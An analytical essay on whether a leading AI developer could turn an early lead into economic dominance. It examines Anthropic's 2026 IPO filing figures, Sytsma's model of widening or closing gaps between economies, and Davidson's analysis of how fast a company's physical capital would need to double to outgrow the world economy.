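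There are two explanations for the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Understanding AI suggests that demand for the company's products may be close to saturation, a ceiling like the one the Omegas hit on Mechanical Turk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a rough patch in which customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to pick up again. The October run rate offers some support for his view. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a large surge in a single month, but also notes a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. The doubling time had also lengthened in late 2025 and then shortened again. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, competition is already limiting Anthropic's growth, and a developer without rivals would not have had the same bad quarter.

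Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers. A leading company that sells access to its model may therefore earn some of its revenue by helping rivals catch up.

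Some of Anthropic's revenue growth came from new customers, but existing ones also spent far more. By September 2026, a group of customers was spending about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. These customers cannot keep increasing their spending at that rate because their budgets are limited.

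### Why the trend cannot simply continue

If revenue grew tenfold every year from the reported $65 billion of July 2026, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly world output, in about 3.2 years. The newer figures, $81 billion for revenue and $118 trillion for world output, give almost the same answer. At the third quarter's slower pace of 47 per cent every three months, it would take less than five years.

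Customers pay for AI out of their own income, so one company's sales cannot keep growing this fast unless the world economy also becomes vastly larger. The trend would probably break well before the final year. After two years of tenfold growth, Anthropic's revenue would be $8.1 trillion, more than the $5 trillion to $6 trillion that *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) estimates for the whole world market for information technology and software. To grow further, the company would have to take over spending that now goes to wages or other industries, or create products that make its customers much richer.

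Anthropic's past growth gives little reason to expect dominance, because the company started from almost nothing and is still small relative to the world economy. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, and its current run rate is about 0.07 per cent of world output. To reach 1 per cent, it would have to grow almost fifteenfold, which would take a little over a year at its 2025 pace, or about one and three-quarter years at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

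### Revenue, value added and profit

Comparing a company's revenue with world output also overstates the company's size. Output, or gross domestic product, counts only value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it pays other companies for goods and services. If it counted revenue instead, a dollar that a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic then pays Amazon would count twice. Profit is smaller than value added because the company must also pay its staff and cover other costs.

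For Anthropic, these measures differ widely. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, The Indian Express reports. If it bought all of that computing and infrastructure from other companies, its value added was at most about $7.3 billion. After all its running costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and as Anthropic's valuation rose, the company had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

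If computing costs were the same share of revenue, annualised revenue of $81 billion would correspond to at most about $36 billion of value added a year, or 0.03 per cent of world output.

The Omegas earned two dollars for each dollar they spent on computing. For a rough comparison, the accounts show that Anthropic took in about 50 cents per dollar of computing in the first half of 2025 and about $1.82 a year later. This improvement matters because the scenario fails at this step if running AI costs more than customers will pay for it. But the Omegas had hardly any other costs at first, and Anthropic has many. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The return it could reinvest has so far been close to zero.

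Operating profit may understate how well the business is doing, because part of the computing bill pays for training models that will earn money only later. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable and notes that it took in about $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. However, if a developer has to keep training new models to hold on to its customers, training is closer to a permanent cost than a one-off investment, and that cost would fall only if rivals stopped improving.

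### Who pays for the next round of compute

Because profits are so small, most of the money for growth comes from investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record. A private sale to six technology companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, brought the total to $107.3 billion. At the rate it generated cash in the first half of the year, the company would need almost 14 years to generate that much. Mowshowitz calculates that by late October, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it.

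In the growth formula, money from investors adds directly to *K*, so a company can expand much faster than its own return allows. It can do so only while investors believe in its future, and it has to tell them a good deal about itself. The Omegas could keep their AI secret because they paid for everything from their earnings. A company that sells shares has to publish its revenue, main costs and largest contracts, which makes it hard to grow to a dominant size unnoticed.

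Compute is also much harder to get than in Tegmark's story. The Omegas rented as many machines as they wanted for each eight-hour round, while Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. By November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it expects about half of the cost to fall before the end of 2030. An earlier version of the filing, which gave a total of $895.4 billion, expected $69.8 billion of that to fall within 12 months. To cover these commitments alone while keeping computing at 55 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $127 billion of revenue in that year, more than 50 per cent above its October run rate.

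Some of the contracts are flexible. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027, but that a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. If Anthropic can't cancel a contract, it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. Borrowing and long contracts speed up growth while sales rise, but they make a fall in sales more dangerous. An industry leader with these commitments could end up needing a rescue even if its AI got no worse.

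Anthropic could also use the compute to improve its AI instead of running more copies of it. According to Mowshowitz, its business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Closing the loop would raise the return on every later round of investment, provided that customers will pay for the better models.

### How large the market is supposed to be

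The largest published claim about the market comes from SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. It put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year, almost a quarter of world output. According to Fortune (2026), AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", or AI for businesses. The rest of the AI figure is $2.4 trillion for infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for advertising. These figures exclude China and Russia.

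A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every customer in the market, as Wang and Seetharaman explain in their Reuters report on SpaceX's filing. It is a ceiling rather than a forecast. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its market data rest partly on its managers' own estimates and calculations, and cautions investors not to give such information undue weight. It also lists as a risk that the company's estimates of the market, and of its ability to capture it, may prove inaccurate.

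Graylin, who has worked in the technology industry for 35 years and studies the economics of AI at Stanford, argues that the $22.7 trillion figure makes sense only if AI replaces people. Businesses and consumers spend $5–6 trillion on information technology and software, so most of the money would have to come from office workers' wages, which he puts at about $30 trillion a year worldwide. This is his inference, but it is hard to see where else so much money could come from. SpaceX would also have to charge nearly as much for the AI as the workers had earned, and its ability to do so would depend on how much competition it faced.

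Anthropic similarly values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and describes its near-term opportunity as expanding that value, in a passage quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*. One per cent of $40 trillion would be about five times Anthropic's current run rate. If AI systems can do this work and customers can put them to use, the size of the market will not limit AI companies for some time.

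### From more AI work to more products

So far, AI has increased the amount of work done much more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by 30 per cent. As in the training of AI models, the steps that AI does not speed up soon limit the gain. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the code works and fit it into the rest of the product.

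Anthropic's own figures are weaker evidence of the same thing. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions in September. Mint reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The two increases cover different periods, and revenue depends more on what customers do with Claude than on how much code Anthropic writes. Still, the 45-fold increase in code has plainly not brought a similar increase in revenue per employee. Much of the extra code may also be worth less than what engineers wrote when each line took longer.

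Customers face the same difficulty when they try to use AI in their own work. Graylin cites a study he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which covered 51 successful AI projects. Companies using the same technology for the same purposes took anywhere from weeks to years to transform their work. Of their hardest problems, 77 per cent involved matters such as managing change, data quality and redesigning how people work. Because the study covers only successes, it probably makes adoption look easier than it usually is.

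Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, found impressive results in software, security and the life sciences in the customer stories in Anthropic's filing, but weak ones elsewhere. A company trying to sell shares has an incentive to pick its best examples, so the weak ones are a bad sign for AI sales in other fields in the near term. Better models may change that, but most work outside software is harder to check, so a person has to judge the result.

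Customers gain more from AI when they supervise it less. In the 51 projects, productivity rose by a median of 71 per cent where the AI worked by itself and passed only difficult cases to a person, and by 30 per cent where a person had to approve its actions. The companies chose how closely to supervise the AI, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. But if supervision explains even some of it, a developer whose customers trust its AI to work alone could sell far more than a rival with equally capable AI that customers feel they have to watch.

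## When an early lead widens and when it closes

A leading company that turns AI work into revenue, and revenue into more AI, widens its lead only if this cycle runs faster for it than for its rivals, who can also copy what it does. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Sytsma, models when the leader's gains outweigh this catching up. It compares two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs of allies.

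The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback within the economy keeps widening its early lead until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, which is only a temporary lead. The size of a lead does not show which kind it is, because a large lead can be shrinking and a small one growing. Having a decisive economic advantage also does not imply that the leader would use its wealth to coerce anyone.

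### Four gaps

The model follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- **Technology (Δ*x*)** is the gap in how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
- **Deployment (Δ*z*)** is the gap in how much labour each economy gets from people and AI together, per person.
- **Hardware (Δ*h*)** is the gap in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
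- **Income (Δ*y*)** is the gap in output per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. It is 0 when the two are equal, 0.69 when the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 when it is a hundred times the follower's. When the gap doubles, the ratio is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

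The newsletter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek to explain why technology and deployment should be measured separately. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. That narrowed the technology gap, but it didn't give China any new data centres or put AI to work in more firms.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

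Δ*y* = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, capital grows in step with productivity and the income gap is Δ*x* + Δ*z*. If investment responds slowly, the capital gap moves 7 to 12 per cent of the way towards the income gap each year.

### How the gaps change

Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

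change in Δ*x* = φ + λx Δ*x* + β × (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)

change in Δ*z* = ξ + ρ Δ*x* + λz Δ*z* − τ × (Δ*z* − Δ*h*, if this is above zero)

change in Δ*h* = ψ + μ Δ*y* + λh Δ*h*

| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates for automated AI research |
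| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much using AI more widely improves it | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | Assumption |
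| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 per cent of output |

If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The term with τ applies only when the leader's deployment lead is larger than its hardware lead. The leader then lacks the chips to run all the AI it could use, which slows deployment.

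### The deployment loop

Sytsma mainly asks what happens after the head start ends, when φ, ξ and ψ are zero. When hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, the follower would catch up if better AI did not lead to wider use.

A technology lead of Δ*x* adds ρ Δ*x* a year to the leader's deployment lead. Catching up removes part of that lead each year, and the two effects balance when Δ*z* equals ρ Δ*x* divided by the size of λz. A deployment lead of that size produces experience and data, which add β times as much to the technology lead. If this is more than the follower recovers through λx, the lead widens. The condition is:

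β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side measures the strength of the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. The right side measures the strength of catching up, and it is positive because both λs are negative. A lead can therefore widen even if AI does not speed up AI research, as long as experience from using AI improves the leader's technology faster than knowledge spreads to the follower. Slow investment delays the resulting income gap but cannot stop the loop.

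If λx is positive, the right side is negative and the condition always holds. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion, but a small positive λx means only that a technology lead tends to grow by itself, perhaps very slowly.

### The hardware-reinvestment loop

When the leader runs short of hardware, its lead in chips and data centres limits how much more AI it can use than the follower. With fast investment, the income gap is then Δ*x* + Δ*h*, and the hardware equation becomes:

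change in Δ*h* = μ Δ*x* + (λh + μ) Δ*h*

The same reasoning as before gives the condition for a widening lead:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which runs more AI. The experience of running it improves the technology, which raises income again. A chip shortage slows everyone down, but it can also protect the leader if it can afford to expand faster than its rivals.

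Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In the "development flywheel", use and technology strongly reinforce each other. In the "scaling wall", they hardly do, and leads fade quickly. In the "stable gap", moderate feedback meets a shortage of hardware. His values give these results:

| Case | Hardware plentiful: β × ρ against λx × λz | Hardware scarce: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
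|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 against 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.01 against 0.015: closes |

With plentiful hardware, the gaps in the flywheel case would eventually double every year, but the leader's hardware cannot keep up with that pace. Once hardware runs short, the gaps take about four and a half years to double, so a twofold lead takes that long to become fourfold.

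In the stable-gap case, only the hardware shortage keeps the lead from widening. Even with the shortage, the lead shrinks so slowly that half of it would remain after about 30 years. Raising both β and μ by a fifth would make the lead widen instead, but by less than half a per cent a year. Two economies on either side of the threshold between widening and closing could therefore look the same for decades.

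### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each run simulated 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investment was either fast or slow.

In about 20 per cent of the runs, the two economies converged. In the others the lead was of the self-widening kind, but that could mean very little in practice. Where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depended on the head start and the speed of investment:

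| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

To build a hundredfold lead from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. A longer head start made such extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. The head start sets the size of the lead when feedback takes over, while the other parameters determine whether that lead then grows.

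The simulated head starts can also be much larger than they sound. At the top of the range, a two-year head start puts the leader about seven times as far along as a rival in technology, deployment or hardware, whereas today's leading developers are only months apart.

In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive. The hardware loop produced another 80 such runs, and the deployment loop alone produced only two. Most leads that began with the deployment loop soon ran into a hardware shortage and then depended on reinvestment to last. When λx was positive, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years, and the fastest cases took three years. Otherwise, the median was about 14.5 years.

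### How much depends on one parameter

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws should be positive. Every positive value leads to divergence, whatever the other parameters are.

About 2,500 runs would be expected to have a positive λx and 1,500 a negative one. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of the runs with a positive λx, or about 78 per cent, and in 82 of those with a negative one, or about 5 per cent. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10 per cent chance but otherwise accepted Sytsma's ranges would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent across all the simulations.

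The newsletter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". The 82 runs support this as a claim about what is possible, but much less as a claim about what is likely, because nearly all the extreme results depend on a technology lead that grows by itself.

The upper limit for λx also rests on little evidence. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software has the same effect as doubling compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying the extra speed by the two fractions gives about 0.5. The fractions are his assumptions, and halving either would halve the limit.

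The estimate also doesn't match how the model uses it. It describes a leader that pulls away at a steady rate, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster the further ahead it is. The two rates are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a twentyfold lead, the leader in the model pulls away three times as fast as the estimate implies.

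The evidence on whether λx is positive today is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to keep a lead in algorithms from shrinking. Copying shrinks the lead further, so λx is probably negative now. But the feedback is getting stronger, and λx could turn positive within a few years.

The ranges also favour the deployment loop. When hardware is plentiful, β × ρ averages 0.25 across draws, while the largest value λx × λz can take with a negative λx is 0.108. Most draws therefore pass the test for a widening lead even when technology spreads to the follower. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and that he chose wide ranges to explore the possibilities. The convergence in his results comes largely from hardware shortages, so chip supply matters more to the outcome than the short list of causes might suggest.

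### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the runs in which the gap later reached a hundredfold, restarted them from the fivefold gap, and changed the parameters to represent two policies.

"Full-stack denial" means tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. It weakens learning from use, increases the effect of hardware shortages, reduces reinvestment and lowers λx. "Ecosystem containment" means technical standards, purchasing rules and other measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

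With a positive λx, the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only 11.5 per cent of cases and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. Without a positive λx, the same policy prevented the gap in 92.8 per cent of cases. The strongest version of containment was less effective, preventing the gap in 0.8 per cent of cases with a positive λx and 19.3 per cent without one, because it does not restrict the leader's investment in hardware.

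The contrast arises partly because strong denial in Sytsma's model lowers λx by only 0.06, which leaves a leader that started at 0.3 with 0.24. The simulations show that a small reduction does little against strong feedback, but they don't show what a government could achieve by stopping the leader's research altogether. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. This best fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early. Without a positive λx, strong denial worked nearly equally well across a range of early starting points. Strength also mattered a great deal in those runs, as weak denial at a fivefold gap prevented only 30.1 per cent of the hundredfold gaps.

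### What the model assumes about AI

In the main model, AI can replace people in every task, so more AI always means proportionally more labour. Sytsma gives a second version in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes, so the benefit of adding AI depends on how easily one can replace the other and on how much AI is already at work.

Suppose AI already does nine times as much work as people, and an economy adds 10 per cent more AI. If the two replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, effective labour rises by about 7.5 per cent. If jobs require both, with an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by only about 1 per cent, and further AI adds less and less.

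Sytsma discusses only the case in which the limit fades as AI spreads. If some essential work still needs people, the limit tightens instead, and a leader with far more AI than its rival might produce only slightly more.

The model also leaves out misuse, loss of control and AI that pursues the wrong aims. A leader that found its systems unreliable would have to deploy them more slowly or stop, and its rivals could use that time to catch up. Sytsma says the results apply only if developers solve these problems.

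His parameters also stay the same however far ahead the leader gets. In reality, a follower far behind has more to copy. He notes that if catching up were stronger at larger gaps, leads would diverge less often, and a lead that would have grown endlessly could end up very large but finite. Because the gaps are logarithms, constant positive feedback keeps increasing the leader's growth advantage. Nearly every run that reached a fiftyfold gap reached a hundredfold one within the 20 years. A real economy would probably meet some limit on the way.

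### When the leader is a firm

Several of the parameters are different for a company than for a bloc, because a bloc has its own workers, customers, banks and factories, while a company has to find these in markets that its rivals also use.

Knowledge probably spreads faster between firms than between blocs, because staff change employers and rivals can train their models on a competitor's answers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured how quickly developers catch up, using scores from LM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a skill, its next models improved by 4.8 points more.

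Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not shrink only because the same few companies released more models.

A fall of 53 per cent in 26 months corresponds to a λx of about −0.35, which is faster than the quickest convergence in Sytsma's range. The comparison is rough, since votes do not measure productivity and voters may struggle to tell two very good answers apart. The scores also leave out models that developers have not released. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the evidence on whether cheap open models are catching up with expensive proprietary ones as sparse and ambivalent, and says the answer depends on how much one values different levels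 of ability. Still, the LM Arena figures show no sign of a positive λx among firms so far.

Learning from use helps a company stay ahead only if it can keep what it learns to itself. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) compares firms that pool the data from their deployed products with firms that each learn only from their own. If all firms draw on the same pool, the leader's extra customers improve its rivals' products too, and the advantage from β falls towards zero. If each firm keeps its data private, the deployment loop can work much as it does between blocs.

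*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models that second case for companies that sell access to their AI over the internet. Better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models. Once a company learns from new data faster than its old data lose their value, the gap between competitors widens, even if they started out equal, until one takes the whole market. This resembles Sytsma's deployment loop, with a company in place of a bloc.

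Zhang and Zhang also include an effect that works against the leader. Customers pay for a model because it is better than the alternatives, so each advance by a rival makes the leader's existing model worth less. The leader must spend part of its income just to keep its position. Their simulations confirm that these effects follow from their assumptions but do not test whether the AI industry has passed the threshold.

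Usage data suggest that AI use has not become more concentrated in a few companies. Raman and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of AI developers whose models were used there, a measure that counts larger shares more heavily, rose 2.7-fold. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so a company could be gaining a hold on customers elsewhere that these figures would miss.

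Income also affects hardware spending differently for a firm than for an economy. Sytsma's highest value for μ represents an economy that spends 10 per cent of its output on AI infrastructure, whereas an AI company can spend more than half of its revenue on computing. But a follower with little revenue can raise money from investors, which reduces the advantage that a leader's higher income gives it in buying chips. A monopoly would have a stronger advantage because it could charge high prices and reinvest the profits. Sytsma leaves this out by assuming competitive markets.

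A company that sells AI also shares the benefits with its customers, who may include its rivals. The customers become more productive and the company receives only the price they pay, whereas a bloc that uses its own AI keeps the extra output. Sytsma does not model trade between the leader and the follower, so his equations cannot show how much of the gain a company would keep.

Finally, the income gap in the model is per person. Between two blocs with similar populations, a hundredfold gap per person is also a hundredfold gap in total output. But a company with the same advantage per worker could still produce far less than the rest of the world. If it employed one ten-thousandth of the world's workers and each produced a hundred times as much as a worker elsewhere, its total output would be only about 1 per cent of everyone else's.

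## Whether one company could outgrow the world economy

A company could outgrow the world only if it had a huge number of workers, human or artificial, and the machines for them to use, however productive each worker was. In his Forethought essay on the economic route to a decisive strategic advantage, Tom Davidson considers whether this could happen. He calls the essay speculative, and most of it is about countries. The case of a single company is easier to follow after that of a country.

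### Growth that speeds up

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. If the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom today, it will still do so in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both cognitive and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He argues that this loop, added to those that already drive growth, would make the growth rate itself keep rising. He illustrates such "superexponential" growth with the equation:

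*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and its only rival with 40 per cent, *k* is 0.001, and the two neither trade nor copy each other:

| Year | Leader's output (growth rate) | Rival's output (growth rate) | Leader's share |
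|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (6%) | 40 (4%) | 60% |
| 10 | 150 (15%) | 67 (7%) | 69% |
| 16 | 1,500 (150%) | 111 (11%) | 93% |

The leader's output becomes infinite before year 17, which is impossible. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists this among the objections to models of explosive growth. But Davidson's argument only needs growth to become very fast for a while. In a footnote, Forethought gives a version of the argument without infinite output. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival and more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

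This is Kokotajlo's picture of two cars on a motorway ramp, applied to whole economies, and it works only while growth is speeding up.

### Why the leader needs more than half

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so growth speeds up most in the largest trading bloc, regardless of which single country is largest. If the United States stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, its share of world output would fall from 25 to 10 per cent in ten years under the same equation. A leader can therefore outgrow the rest of the world without trade only if it already produces more than half of world output.

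Davidson doubts that the United States could reach half of world output through good trade deals alone. With only a quarter of world output, it could not credibly threaten to walk away from a deal, and trade has not given it a majority in the past hundred years. A lead in AI might get it to half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison is loose, because a share can rise eightfold only if it starts below 12.5 per cent, and the American share is already twice that.

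Even a leader with more than half of world output depends on imports. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. Recovering would take almost 50 years at today's growth rates, about 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. He therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss, reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

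His own equation suggests a larger loss, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. If both economies in the example shrank to a third of their size, the leader would need 48 years instead of 16 to reach a 93 per cent share. The leader would lose by leaving even without a collapse. Together the two economies would start out growing at 10 per cent a year, while the leader alone would start at 6 per cent. After five years, it would be 29 per cent poorer than if it had kept trading and taken 60 per cent of the joint output.

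Davidson also considers whether a winning coalition would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could solve this problem, as could a government able to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A company under one management has less reason to worry about parts of it breaking away. But in Davidson's equation, an economy as small as Anthropic, which accounts for at most about 0.03 per cent of world output, would fall too far behind to catch up if it grew by itself. A company would have to reach more than half of world output by some other means before accelerating growth could give it an advantage.

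### The race for physical capital

Davidson expects a monopoly on frontier AI to give the company nearly all cognitive labour, because AI would eventually do far more of it than people. But others own almost all physical capital. Forethought estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion by multiplying world output of roughly $100 trillion by a typical capital-to-output ratio of 4.

To get enough physical capital, the company would have to build factories and robots that could build more of both, before a rival automated AI research and ended its monopoly. Buying the capital would take too long. Even at $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, the company would need 200 years to buy half of today's stock.

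Davidson assumes that the company already has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months left, which he calls a generous assumption. Eight doublings would give it $256 trillion and nine would give it $512 trillion, so it needs nine doublings in nine months, or one a month.

To reach exactly $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the race lasts 8.6 times as long as one doubling if the rest of the world stands still. It lasts longer if others are building too:

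| Time for the company's capital to double | Time to overtake if the rest of the world's capital stays constant | Time to overtake if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 months | 5.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 17 years | Never |

Davidson estimates one doubling a year in the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have to keep its monopoly for between 8.6 and 17 years to outgrow the world economy, while today's leading developers are only months apart. Davidson notes that outgrowing the world would be much easier if the company could hold its monopoly indefinitely.

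The starting sum matters less than the doubling time. A company starting with $100 billion, a little less than Anthropic raised in November 2026, would need about 12 doublings instead of 8.6. The target is also uncertain, because much of the world's capital is housing, offices and shops, which are of little use for building more factories. Counting only a quarter of the $400 trillion would reduce the 8.6 doublings to 6.6, which would still take more than six years at one doubling a year.

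Davidson thought monthly doubling right after AGI was unlikely, and concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. In a note he added later, he says he now thinks the analysis should start from the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Such AI would be far more capable than the first AGI, so it might invent machines that multiply much faster, which makes it more likely that a company would outgrow the world.

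The note gives no new doubling time or probability. In its analysis, the company's prospects also depend more on feedback in AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate is still too weak to sustain itself.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

A simple estimate of the doubling time comes from how soon a robot pays for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and earns twice its price each year. If a company spent all the earnings of a large fleet on more robots at that price, the fleet would double in about four months, and outside investment could make it grow faster. But earnings per robot would probably fall as more robots competed with one another. The robots would also need factories, materials and electricity, which may take longer to expand.

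*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes these other inputs. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and other tables of the equipment each industry owns. He then applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In a much simplified version, machines worth $100 make enough new machines each year to replace the worn-out ones and add $70 worth more. If the new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year.

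Binder's actual estimate of the doubling time is also about a year. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people do, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. Robots would remove that limit. Even if the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

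The price of robots affects growth less than one might expect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would double in just over two years. The one-year figure is in line with a 2025 estimate by Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar.

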